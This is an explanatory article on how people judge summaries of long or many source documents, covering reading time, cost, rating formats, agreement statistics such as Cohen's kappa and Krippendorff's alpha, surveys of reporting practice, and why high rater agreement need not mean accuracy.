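# Human evaluation of summaries when raters cannot read all the sources

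## What is being judged, and why can raters not read all the sources?

In human evaluation of summaries, people judge how well a short text represents a longer one. The longer text may be one document, such as a novel, or many, such as a week of news coverage or a hundred papers on one drug. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language, use these judgments to compare summarization systems and to test automatic scores that might replace human raters.

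A rater is anyone who judges a summary, whether a crowd worker, a trained annotator or a subject expert. The source collection is everything the summary has to represent, whether one long text or many documents. Judging is fairly simple when the rater can read the source collection first. In *SummEval* (2020), a widely used evaluation of news summaries, raters carefully read an article and then scored several summaries of it from 1 to 5. Few people have time to read a whole book or research literature before judging a summary of it.

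### The qualities judged

The raters for *SummEval* scored four qualities. Relevance is whether the summary contains all the important content of the article and only that. Consistency is whether its facts match the article's. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, and coherence is how well the sentences hold together as a whole. Later researchers mostly write "faithfulness" for consistency, and "informativeness", "salience" or "content selection" for roughly the same thing as relevance. Below, faithfulness means whether the sources support the statements in a summary, and coverage means whether the summary includes what matters most in the sources.

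Definitions of faithfulness differ in strictness. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) count a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not directly state, heavily imply or logically entail it, even if the statement is true. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) let raters consult credible outside references for general knowledge. The definition can change which summaries score higher, because human writers more often add background on purpose. When Liu and colleagues ran automatic fact checks on popular-science summaries of research papers, the human-written ones scored below the average of five language models when only the source counted, but recovered when outside knowledge counted too.

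A rater can judge fluency and coherence from the summary alone. In *SNaC* (2022), raters read summaries of books and films a few sentences at a time and marked coherence errors against the text that came before. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had raters read summaries of 100 recently published books without seeing the books, highlight whatever confused them and write a question about it. In one summary, a character named Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia. The rater had gathered that Cynthia was Proctor's mother, and asked how a mother and son could marry. Something is clearly wrong in the summary, but a rater would need the novel to find out what. *BooookScore* left faithfulness out of its direct evaluation because of the length of the books.

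Raters need the sources to judge faithfulness and coverage. Liu and colleagues' rating guidelines describe key information as the points that a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential, so identifying it takes someone who knows the source. Good prose is a poor guide to either quality. With the source document on screen, their raters scored human-written summaries above the models' by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence, the same raters scored GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the humans by 0.13 to 0.25 points. A rater who sees only the summaries can still judge coherence, on which those two models do well.

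Raters also have trouble telling the qualities apart. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, first tried all four *SummEval* qualities and got agreement close to zero. It then kept only coherence and consistency.

### How long the reading takes

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English at 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute and fiction at 200 to 320. The table applies those rates to three source collections.

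| Source collection | Words | Time at the average rate | Range for most adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten news articles of 500 words | 5,000 | 21 minutes | 17 to 29 minutes |
| A novel of 120,000 tokens | about 90,000 | 5 hours 46 minutes | 4.7 to 7.5 hours |
| A hundred research papers | 590,600 | 41 hours | 33 to 56 hours |

Tokens are the words and word fragments used to measure text length for language models. The novel's word count is estimated using the usual rule of thumb of three English words to four tokens. The novel's length is typical, since *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested summarizers on 26 recent works of fiction that averaged 121,467 tokens. The table assumes 5,906 words per paper, the average that Krishna and colleagues report for one common dataset of scientific articles. Biomedical articles in another dataset average 3,092 words, and a hundred of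 those would take about 22 hours to read.

These times are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the whole job, because they cover one pass at ordinary speed, with no rereading, note-taking or searching. Speed reading does not help much. Brysbaert cites a review by Rayner and colleagues that found rates above 1,000 words per minute impossible without severe loss of understanding, and even at 1,000 words per minute the hundred papers would take almost ten hours. To judge the coverage of a report built on a hundred papers, a rater may also need to know about papers that the report's author left out or never found.

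The summaries that Kim and colleagues tested averaged 594 tokens, which takes under two minutes to read, while the books were about 200 times as long. They called it infeasible, in cost and time, to have people read books of this length solely to judge summaries. Someone who has read a book can judge several summaries of it, but each new book requires another full reading.

### Confirming a claim and ruling it out

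Long sources are a bigger problem for some judgments than for others. A claim, meaning a single checkable statement from the summary, is supported if at least one passage in the source collection supports it, so a rater who finds that passage can usually stop. To establish that a claim is unsupported, a rater must rule out every passage in the collection.

Outright contradictions are easier to check. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one summary said that a character called Maggie had a "brief affair" with a doctor, which is refuted by a single sentence in the book stating that the two are married. Another summary said that Patricia Liu discovered that June had sold her daughter's manuscript and confronted June about it. The rater rejected this claim because Patricia never confronts June. No quotation can show that a scene is missing from the novel, so only someone who knows the entire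 novel can confirm it.

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 unfaithful claims by the type of reasoning needed to refute them. Raters could refute 36.8% directly from the text, while 50.2% required indirect reasoning about the story. For 107 of the 3,158 claims in the full dataset, raters could not cite evidence for or against the claim, even though they had already read the books and had the full text available.

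The same pattern appears with much shorter sources. Krishna and colleagues had raters check summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, texts that take about 13 to 20 minutes to read. Nearly all the raters they questioned used keyword search, especially for incorrect statements, because they had to search the source thoroughly before they could confidently mark a statement "Incorrect". Search worked well for names, but one rater found it less helpful for emotions and words with synonyms, so finding no match is weak evidence that something is absent.

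Some claims are hard to confirm. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one rater knew at once whether a claim such as "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism" was true, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another said that the accurate citation for claims about style and intent would be the whole book. A passage that seems to support a claim can also mislead a rater who hasn't read the rest, because characters may lie and later papers may correct earlier ones.

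Coverage is even harder to judge than faithfulness, because an omission leaves no claim in the summary for the rater to check against the sources. A rater may happen to find a striking event that the summary lacks, but to decide that it matters more than what the summary includes, the rater has to know the rest of the source collection. To say that nothing important is missing, the rater has to know the whole collection.

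When a rater short of time finds no support for a claim, the sources may contain none, or the rater may have stopped too soon. Kim and colleagues gave their raters a "can't verify" label separate from "unfaithful", which at least distinguishes unresolved claims from false ones, as a yes-or-no question would not.

### Rating formats

In a scale rating, the rater gives the summary a number for each quality, often from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale) and sometimes from 1 to 100. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two summaries and picks the better one. In per-claim judging, somebody splits the summary into claims, and the rater then answers yes or no for each. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts, including summaries. It found no dominant format: 26% used binary judgments, 22% pairwise comparisons,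 22% Likert scales and 21% other numeric scales.

Per-claim answers turn into a score by simple averaging. If a summary has *n* claims and *f*ᵢ is 1 when the rater finds claim *i* faithful and 0 otherwise, then

faithfulness = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) / *n*

A summary with 17 faithful claims out of 20 scores 0.85. The score weights every claim equally, so naming the wrong murderer lowers it no more than getting a minor character's job wrong. It also doesn't measure coverage, because all the claims come from the summary itself.

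Pairwise comparison shows which of two summaries is better, but not whether either is good. Researchers can also derive pairwise results from rankings. Liu and colleagues hired raters to rank six summaries at a time. A summary's win rate against another is the share of rankings that place it higher. Human-written summaries had win rates of 0.66 to 0.90 against those of the five models. Liu and colleagues warn that asking only for an overall preference, without a separate score for each quality, can favor fluent summaries even when their coverage is poor.

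### Agreement statistics

Researchers usually have several raters judge the same items and measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely their answers match. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It makes raters look more reliable than they are whenever one answer is much more common than the other, because two people who nearly always say "faithful" will match most of the time even if neither looks at the source.

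Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own proportions of yes and no but answered independently:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and negative values are worse than chance.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 claims. Each calls 90 faithful and 10 unfaithful, and they agree on 86, so *p*ₒ is 0.86. By chance, both would say "faithful" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "unfaithful" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. Kappa is low because only three of the ten claims each rater called unfaithful were the same, and unfaithful claims are what the evaluation is meant to find. The raters both said "faithful" on 83 claims and disagreed on the other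 14. If each had called 50 claims faithful and they had still agreed on 86, kappa would have been 0.72.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to items that fall mostly into one category. Ratings of summaries have this imbalance. In the study by Kim and colleagues, raters marked about 90% of the best system's claims faithful, the same proportion as in the example. Low kappa here can reflect real disagreement about the few bad claims, or there may be too few bad claims to measure agreement on them. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, where they coded what research papers disclose about their annotators. So few papers reported annotators' nation of origin that chance-corrected agreement on that item was negative, although the coders mostly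 gave the same answer.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each claim, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree, so if three raters split two to one, the share is one in three. It averages these shares over all claims and corrects for chance using the overall proportion of each answer.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. It works with any number of raters and with missing answers. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients may suit many language tasks better than kappa, but that the weights make a given value even harder to interpret.

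Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the same summaries. It is the number of pairs ranked the same way in both orderings, minus the number ranked in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four summaries make six pairs, so if two orderings differ on one pair, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Researchers use tau to check whether a less laborious procedure, such as judging only some of a summary's claims, ranks summaries the way the full procedure does. Tau can be high even when both procedures are wrong in the same way.

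## What does careful judging cost, and how often is it done?

Even when the source is short, reading it takes up much of a careful rater's paid time. Krishna and colleagues suggested that freelancers rating summaries of biomedical articles spend 15 minutes reading the article, 5 minutes on each of three summaries, and 5 minutes adjusting the three ratings against one another. The freelancers charged $20 an hour, so rating three summaries of one article cost about $12 per rater, or $35 for the three raters the study used.

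Summaries of books cost far more to judge. For *BooookScore*, Chang and colleagues paid $15 per summary for about half an hour's work. They spent $3,000 and 100 hours on 200 summaries, two for each of their 100 books. That did not cover reading the books, which averaged 190,000 tokens, or about 142,500 words. At Brysbaert's average reading rates, a book that long takes nine to ten hours to read. Paying one rater per book to read it at the same hourly rate would have added 900 to 1,000 hours and $27,000 to $30,000, not counting the time to check claims against the book. Kim and colleagues avoided this expense by hiring people who had already read the books.

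### How often people judge long summaries

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers, published between June 2018 and September 2022, that tested summarizers on datasets whose summaries average at least 150 words. They found that 73% of the papers had no human evaluation of long summaries. No one judged any summaries in 101 of them, and people judged only short summaries in another 17.

The other 44 papers reported little that readers could check. Several raters judged each summary in 33 of them, but only 12 papers reported agreement between raters. Nine showed the instructions or the rating interface. Most covered fewer than 50 summaries, yet only 12 included any statistical analysis. Two released the raw judgments. Krishna and colleagues wrote to researchers who had collected ratings of biomedical summaries. They obtained some examples from two of the papers, but the replies mentioned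 lost access and compliance problems.

Eleven of the 44 papers gave no details about who the raters were. Nine used crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Such workers may not be accurate enough for this work. On a screening test by Krishna and colleagues, they spotted planted errors with 62% accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%, while freelancers with professional writing experience reached 90%.

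Twenty of the surveyed papers described human evaluation of long summaries as slow, difficult and expensive, mainly because the summaries and sources are long. Thirteen said it requires experts. These are researchers' remarks about their own work, and few of the papers gave enough detail for others to estimate the hours involved.

### Whether reporting has improved

Mei and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, although only 26 of the 284 papers they reviewed by hand are about summarization. They began with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They used votes from three language models to select papers that studied long machine-written text and included a human evaluation, which left 1,891. Five people then read a sample of 356 from 2024 and 2025, kept the 284 that met both conditions, and recorded which of 20 details about its human evaluation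 each paper reported.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| Qualities rated | 98% |
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
| Reason for choosing those qualities | 52% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46% |
| Where the researchers recruited raters | 35% |
| How they resolved disagreements | 30% |
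| Payment | 29% |
| Rating interface or its code | 28% |
| Earlier work supporting the choice of qualities | 26% |
| Steps to ensure quality, such as training | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% |
| Who was eligible to take part | 14% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Filtering of unreliable ratings | 6% |
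| Sample size chosen by power analysis | 0% |

A power analysis calculates in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Without one, a study that finds no difference between two summarizers may have been too small to detect one.

More than half the papers reported seven details or fewer. Mei and colleagues expected most to report 15 or 16, since not every detail applies to every study, but only five reported more than 13. The counting was generous, because even a vague mention earned credit. It was also somewhat noisy. In a trial on five papers, the contributors matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time (kappa 0.51), so small differences between rows mean little.

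The two surveys do not clearly show whether practice has improved. Among papers with several raters, 36% reported agreement in the earlier survey, by Krishna and colleagues, and 51% in the later one. But the earlier figure comes from only 33 papers, so chance could explain the difference, and the later figure mostly concerns tasks other than summarization. Statistical analysis seems to have become less common. Twelve of the 44 papers in the earlier survey (27%) did some, while 10% of those in the later survey reported an error or confidence interval, which is a narrower criterion.

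Mei and colleagues found that reporting stayed roughly flat from 2023 to 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini to label all 1,891 papers and relied only on questions where its labels had matched human labels more than 75% of the time.

The share of papers on long machine-written text that include human evaluation has also fallen. Language models classified 61% of these papers as including it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, but the total number of papers on long text almost tripled. In about half of the papers reviewed by hand, a language model did some of the judging. A fifth of those papers used it for qualities that no person rated.

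### Judging what needs no sources

Some researchers recruit raters but ask them only about qualities they can judge from the summary alone. For *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization*, Vuong, Mai and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate summaries of 40 sets of news articles, half in English and half in Vietnamese. The rating form mentions five criteria but defines only four: grammaticality, non-redundancy, referential clarity (whether it is clear who or what each name or pronoun refers to), and structure and coherence. A well-written summary could get full marks on all four even if every fact in it were invented.

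Cost does not fully explain this choice. The raters had the source articles and instructions to read them first, which takes about nine minutes for an average English set. They could have judged faithfulness and coverage if Vuong and colleagues had asked them to. Vuong and colleagues took their criteria from the guidelines of DUC 2007, a summarization evaluation held almost two decades earlier, so convention probably played a part. They nonetheless conclude that the human evaluation confirms better "informativeness", which no rater scored. They also excluded raters who agreed poorly with the others, which makes the remaining ratings look more consistent whether or not they are right. They give no agreement figure.

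Chang and colleagues were more explicit about what they did not measure. Their raters marked 1,193 confusing passages in summaries of books they had not read. Other raters checked the marks and accepted 79.7% as real problems. This measures the share of marks that were justified, but not how many problems the first raters missed.

The most common problems were omissions, but raters could mark only those they could detect from the summary itself. One summary mentions "a mysterious man" without saying who he is, which a rater can question. If the summary had left him out, the rater would have had nothing to mark. A summary can therefore score better on coherence alone by saying less. Chang and colleagues compared two ways of summarizing a book in pieces. Raters marked 353 problems in summaries made by merging summaries of separate sections, and 840 in those made by updating one running summary.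 The running summaries were also more detailed, and raters sometimes preferred them for that reason.

In *Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice* (Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), three of the researchers rated machine-written summaries for hallucinations, meaning statements that the source does not support. They compared each summary with a human-written one rather than with the sources, some of which were too long and technical. Three systems averaged 4.75 to 4.84 out of 5, where 5 meant no discernible hallucinations. These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the raters could not tell a false detail from a true one when the human summary did not cover the point.

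### Skimming

The same three researchers later discussed how they had read the summaries. One had read closely enough to retell each one in their own words, while the other two had mostly skimmed. The summaries covered six kinds of document, including news, Reddit posts and research papers. The summaries of US government reports, which were around 500 words of unbroken plain text, were especially hard to read.

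Their scores fit this account. For readability, the close reader gave the human-written government summaries an average of 2.8 out of 5, while the two skimmers gave them 4.5 and 4.0. All three gave at least 4.8 to the news summaries, which average 56 words. The close reader gave the Reddit summaries 5.0, while the others gave them 3.8 and 4.0, so the close reader was not stricter across the board. Still, this explanation came after the fact and covers only three people, and nobody timed their reading.

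The average scores stayed stable despite the skimming. Raters scored one system's summaries in two rounds, and average readability was 3.97 in the first and 4.06 in the second. Stable averages are therefore poor evidence that raters read carefully. Demeter and colleagues had planned a larger human evaluation but dropped it because they no longer thought it would be meaningful.

### Changes over a long session

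Researchers sometimes blame fatigue for poor ratings without measuring it. In *A Conversational Agent for Providing Personalized Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) Support*, a study of a chatbot about HIV-prevention medicine, each participant supplied 450 data points. The researchers attribute unexplained variation in the ratings mainly to fatigue. But the participants were neither clinicians nor potential patients, and people who are unsure what a good answer looks like also rate inconsistently.

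*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches over ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured with a version of kappa that bases chance agreement on the number of labels available. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds, and two of the three raters increasingly gave the same label several times in a row.

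Agreement held steady between the first two batches, when the raters sped up most, and fell most sharply after their pace had leveled off, so haste does not seem to explain the drop. The time between raters' labels mattered more. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues mainly blame scheduling, since the raters were students and the later batches ran into tests and deadlines. However, these time gaps grew as the project went on, so it is hard to separate the effect of scheduling from that of fatigue.

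Raters can also speed up because they have learned the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeling techniques of social influence worked significantly faster when they repeated the task, while Krippendorff's alpha rose only slightly, from 0.319 to 0.327. Krishna and colleagues' raters got much faster after the first fifth of a summary's claims, probably because they were becoming familiar with the source.

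There is less evidence on accuracy. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, a study of people who score student tests, found that evening shifts were slightly less accurate than day shifts. The study's main explanation is that evening shifts are shorter, so scorers get less uninterrupted practice, but it also mentions fatigue as a possible cause.

Raters' strictness can change even in a session too short to tire them. In an experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. When they came late, the two weakest items got lower scores and the best item got somewhat higher ones. Early on, workers apparently held back extreme scores in case something better or worse was coming.

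Graders may become harsher as they work through a long sequence. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) studied records from Canvas, universities' course management software. Assignments graded later received lower marks and more negative comments, and the quality of the grading was worse. The difference in marks was 3 to 4 points out of 100, according to Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading*. Canvas listed students alphabetically by default. KQED reports that when a few instructors graded from Z to A, students with names early in the alphabet got the lower marks, which suggests that the order of grading caused the difference.

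None of these people were rating long summaries, so the size of any such effect on those ratings is uncertain. An equal shift on a scale from 1 to 5 would be 0.12 to 0.16 points, almost as large as the smallest gap Liu and colleagues found between human and machine summaries for informativeness and faithfulness. Showing each rater the summaries in a different random order would stop the drift from consistently favoring one system, though raters would still get just as tired. Canvas added a random-order option for instructors in May 2024.

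## How far do raters agree, and does agreement show they are right?

Two raters may give the same summary of a novel different scores because they disagree about what matters. One may think the summary had to mention the heroine's divorce, while the other considers it a side plot. They may also differ in strictness. If the summary says she hates her father, and the novel shows them quarreling twice, one rater may accept the claim and the other reject it. Or one rater may have found a passage that refutes a claim, while the other missed it.

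Raters can reasonably disagree about what matters, and more reading may not settle the disagreement. Differences in strictness do little harm when the same rater scores every system's summary. But if one rater has found a source passage that refutes a claim in the summary, that rater is right, and averaging the two scores dilutes the finding. Agreement statistics do not distinguish these kinds of disagreement from one another or from inconsistent scoring.

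### Changing the reference summary or the rater

Some of the best evidence on this comes from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 2001. Retired information analysts wrote reference summaries for sets of about ten documents. They then scored each system's summary for coverage, meaning how much of a reference summary's content it expressed. In *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, Harman and Over measured how the scores changed with a different reference summary, a different rater or both.

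| What changed | Summary length | Document sets | Scores compared | Average gap between highest and lowest | Correlation between systems' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference summary (2001) | 50 words | 20 | 2 | 47.8% | 0.64 |
| Rater (2002) | 50 words | 6 | 3 | 47.6% | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Both (2003) | 100 words | 30 | 4 | 69.1% | 0.79 to 0.90 |

For 200-word summaries, the gap was 42.5% when the reference changed and 37.1% when the rater changed.

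The choice of reference probably mattered more than the choice of rater, even though the first two gaps are almost identical. The gap between the highest and lowest score tends to grow with the number of scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap among three is 1.5 times the expected gap between two. By that rough correction, two raters using the same reference would have differed by about 32%. The 2003 figure is harder to compare because the summaries were longer and the writers had a specific question to address.

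Careful readers can summarize the same documents very differently. Two analysts wrote reference summaries for a set of documents about crashes of US military aircraft. One wrote that crashes are more common than people might suspect, and that only the serious ones get much press coverage. The other listed crashes by year and type of aircraft. A system's summary that resembled one of these would score poorly against the other.

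In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, Lin and Hovy (2002) found that, across the 2001 data, one person's summary of a document set covered only about 29% of the content of another person's. Raters scored the coverage and gave partial credit for partial matches. The best system reached about 19%. A low coverage score may therefore mean only that the summary's writer and the reference's writer chose different material.

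Despite these large gaps, the systems stayed in roughly the same order. The last column of the table gives the correlations between the systems' median scores under different references, raters or both. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell exactly together. The 0.64 is weaker evidence of stability than the later figures because it comes from only 12 systems, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9. Harman and Over call their experiments too small to be conclusive.

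### Why noisy scores can still rank systems

Averaging explains most of this stability. A simple model of one score is

score = system's quality + rater's strictness + random error

At DUC, one rater normally scored all the systems' summaries of a given document set. The rater's strictness therefore canceled out when researchers compared two systems, as long as the rater was equally strict with all systems. In the 2003 data, raters differed a lot in overall strictness, but Harman and Over found no clear sign that particular raters favored particular systems (p = 0.29).

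If the random errors on different document sets are independent, averaging over *n* sets divides their standard deviation by √*n*. Suppose one system truly deserves a score 0.1 higher than another, and the measured difference on a single document set has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The better system then scores higher 63% of the time on one document set and 93% of the time when scores are averaged over 20 sets.

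Some of the apparent error arises because systems do well on some document sets and badly on others. This accounted for about 30% of the variation in the 2003 scores, while overall differences between systems accounted for about 9%. Having more people rate the same few sets would not help much. Researchers need more sets, which means more reading. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, estimated 25 minutes to read or skim ten documents and 5 minutes to judge each summary. At that rate, comparing two systems on 30 document sets takes one rater 17.5 hours. Just reading 30 novels of 90,000 words each would take about 173 hours.

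Averaging also does little to separate systems with similar scores. Lin and Hovy worked out how the 2001 rankings would change if they used the highest or the lowest score wherever a rater had scored the same material inconsistently. They could produce 162 different rankings of 16 entries, which included human writers and simple baselines. The two human writers always ranked highest, though, and most of the reordering was among entries with similar scores.

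Averaging ratings cannot remove an error that raters share. If most raters reward smooth prose when they are supposed to judge content, adding more raters makes the average more precise but leaves that bias in place.

None of this helps someone decide whether to trust one particular summary. Harman and Over warn that the scores are not reliable for individual document sets. A reader with one summary of one book could only average over more raters, each of whom would have to read the book.

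### Raters who contradict themselves

Many systems at DUC 2001 built summaries by copying sentences from the source, so raters often compared the same sentence with the same part of a reference summary several times. Lin and Hovy found conflicting scores for the same material in 1,076 of 5,921 judgments (18%) of single-document summaries, and in 7.6% of judgments of summaries of document sets. Later researchers have cited the single-document result as showing that raters matched their own earlier judgments 82% of the time. That figure may be too high, because raters could contradict themselves only on repeated material, and Lin and Hovy do not report how many of the remaining judgments involved any.

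Identical summaries allow a cleaner test of a rater's consistency. At the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), DUC's successor, research groups could enter two versions of a system, and the two sometimes produced identical text. The same expert then scored both copies, usually with other summaries in between. Gillick and Liu found 226 such pairs in the 2009 data. The expert gave both copies the same score for overall quality in 119 pairs, or 53%. Of the other 107 pairs, 92 differed by one point on a ten-point scale.

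Some experts scored identical summaries much more consistently than others. In *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012) calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each expert's two sets of scores for these summaries. Among the seven experts in 2011, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.93 for responsiveness, an overall score, and from 0.52 to 0.87 for readability, although a rater can judge readability without the sources.

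Owczarzak and colleagues then dropped all the topics scored by the two least consistent experts. The new system rankings still correlated with the originals at about 0.94 or higher for every quality they looked at. This is good evidence that random inconsistency has little effect on rankings averaged over many topics. But it can't rule out a bias shared by all seven experts, since the remaining five would have it too.

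### Crowd workers and experts

Gillick and Liu tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could reproduce the experts' rankings from TAC. They chose eight systems and had two workers score each system's summaries on 44 topics, at a total cost of $55. Two workers' overall scores for the same summary differed by an average of 2.4 points out of 10. Differences between raters accounted for 44% of the variation in the workers' scores and 28% of the variation in the experts' scores. Differences between systems accounted for 5% of the variation for the workers and 13% for the experts.

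The workers also made a mistake that more ratings would probably not have fixed. One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words. Both groups gave it the highest score for language, as expected, since a journalist wrote the sentences to be read together. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, while the workers ranked it first, though only by 7.06 to 7.03. The workers ranked it fourth for content, which they scored separately, so they seem to have let readability influence their overall scores.

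Lack of expertise may not be the only reason. The workers saw two reference summaries but not the source documents. The average worker did only about five of the tasks, so each system's average score also depended on which workers scored it. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of submissions as too hasty.

*SummEval* shows a different problem with crowd ratings, which is that they can differ little between good and bad summaries. It prints five example summaries with average scores from experts and crowd workers. The experts' averages run from 1.7 to 5.0, while the workers' run only from 2.8 to 4.4. One summary, of a story about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace, says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", apparently confusing the cover with a camera. Experts gave it 2.0 for consistency with the article, and gave 5.0 to another summary of the same story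 without the error. The workers gave the two summaries 3.4 and 3.8.

The researchers picked these examples to illustrate common problems, so they don't show how often this happens. But they help explain why crowd workers' scores can look reasonable and still be of little use. If all the workers stay near the middle of the scale, their scores will rarely be far apart, but the scores will hardly distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

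### Agreement depends on the summaries

Raters agree more easily when one summary is clearly better. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *SQuALITY*, had people write and judge summaries that answered questions about science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words. In one test, three raters per story scored a human-written answer and two machine-written ones for correctness, coverage and overall quality. Across 100 questions, every rater put the human answer first on all three criteria. For overall quality, the human answers averaged 91 out of 100, and the two systems' answers averaged 18 and 28. One of the systems could process only the first 1,024 tokens of each story, and the stories averaged 5,200 tokens.

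Agreement was much lower when people wrote all the answers. Four writers answered each question, and each then ranked the other three answers. The writers were about as well prepared as raters can be, since they had read the story and answered the same questions. They matched the combined ranking on 76% of pairs.

Even that figure overstates agreement, because each reviewer's own ranking was part of the combined one. Nobody ranked their own answer, so only two people directly compared any given pair. If the combined ranking were a simple average, reviewers ranking at random would match it about 65% of the time.

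Machine-written summaries are now much closer to human ones than they were in 2022, so the reviewers' 76% is probably a better guide to current comparisons than the unanimous verdict. Raters could disagree more than before simply because the summaries are harder to tell apart.

The spread of quality also matters in *Beyond N-Grams*. When the researchers cut the four *SummEval* qualities to two, agreement rose from near zero to an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness, meaning how well a summary captures the main ideas. (The study's discussion of its limitations calls the second quality consistency.)

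The researchers made another change that could explain the improvement. They damaged a third of the summaries, for example by scrambling sentences or swapping names, because scores in an earlier trial had clustered too closely. Damaged summaries are easier to recognize as bad, and a wider range of quality tends to raise alpha even if the raters are no more careful.

Conversely, raw agreement can look high while chance-corrected agreement is modest. In *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026), three raters used a 1-to-5 scale to score claims from summaries of financial reports.

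| What raters judged | Claims | All three gave the same score | Highest and lowest within one point | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the numbers were right | 167 | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.595 |
| Whether the source supported the analysis | 171 | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.479 |
| Whether a number went with the right explanation | 139 | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.532 |

The three raters were unanimous on about seven claims in ten. When they disagreed, it was usually by a lot: on 19% to 25% of claims, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Small differences in strictness are unlikely to explain these gaps, because they would mostly produce gaps of one point. Zhou and colleagues gave all three raters the same extracts, so the gaps can't come from one rater searching the report harder. The raters must have interpreted the same evidence differently, or one of them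 overlooked something in it.

Krishna and colleagues found that raters' faithfulness scores varied less when they judged a summary piece by piece than when they scored it as a whole. However, more consistent scores are not necessarily more accurate.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose 10 of 100 claims about a novel are unfaithful. Two contradict a famous scene, and the other eight conflict with passages deep in the book. Two raters who skim the book will reject the two obvious errors and accept everything else. They agree on all 100 claims and their kappa is a perfect 1, but they have missed eight of the ten errors.

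If a rater who reads closely and catches all ten errors replaces one of them, agreement drops to 92% and kappa falls to 0.31. By the usual statistics, the second pair is much less reliable, even though it includes the only careful rater. If a third rater also skims, a majority vote will overrule the careful one on all eight hidden errors.

Low agreement limits how accurate raters can be on average. When two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If they agree on a share *a* of the claims, their average accuracy is at most (1 + *a*) / 2, when they are right every time they agree, and at least (1 − *a*) / 2, when they are wrong every time they agree. With 76% agreement, average accuracy could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, and with perfect agreement it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

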